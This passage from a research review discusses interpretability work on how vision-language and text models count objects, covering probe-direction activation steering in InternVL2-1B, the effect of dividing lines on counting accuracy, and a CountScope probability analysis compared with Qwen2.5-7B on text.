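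El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the activations in InternVL2-1B along a probe's direction, from the model's wrong number towards the right one. On one dataset, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while shifts in random directions didn't help. The probe's direction evidently influences the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose each shift, so the gain doesn't show that the model already represented that count.

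### Dividing an image with lines

Hasani and colleagues also drew lines that divided images of 10 to 20 objects into four rows. When the model had to give the total immediately, the lines raised its accuracy from 10.0%, about what it would get by always giving the same number, to 50.4%. When asked to reason in writing about undivided images, the model reached only 15.3%.

CountScope gave the correct count of a row an average probability of 0.37 in the last three rows when there were lines, compared with 0.18 without lines. Hasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model splits the task into smaller counts. If those probabilities reflected how often each row's count was right, adding the rows would rarely give the right total, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05 even with a perfect first row. Either CountScope misses much of the information the model has about each row, or the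 lines help in some other way.

The result is the opposite in text, where vertical bars made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate on lists of similar length when it answered immediately. Perhaps the image encoder does part of the counting within each row, which leaves the language model enough layers to add the rows. A text model has to count the parts and add them in the same layers. Nobody has tested this explanation, but patching each row separately would show whether the answer changes by the difference in that row's count.
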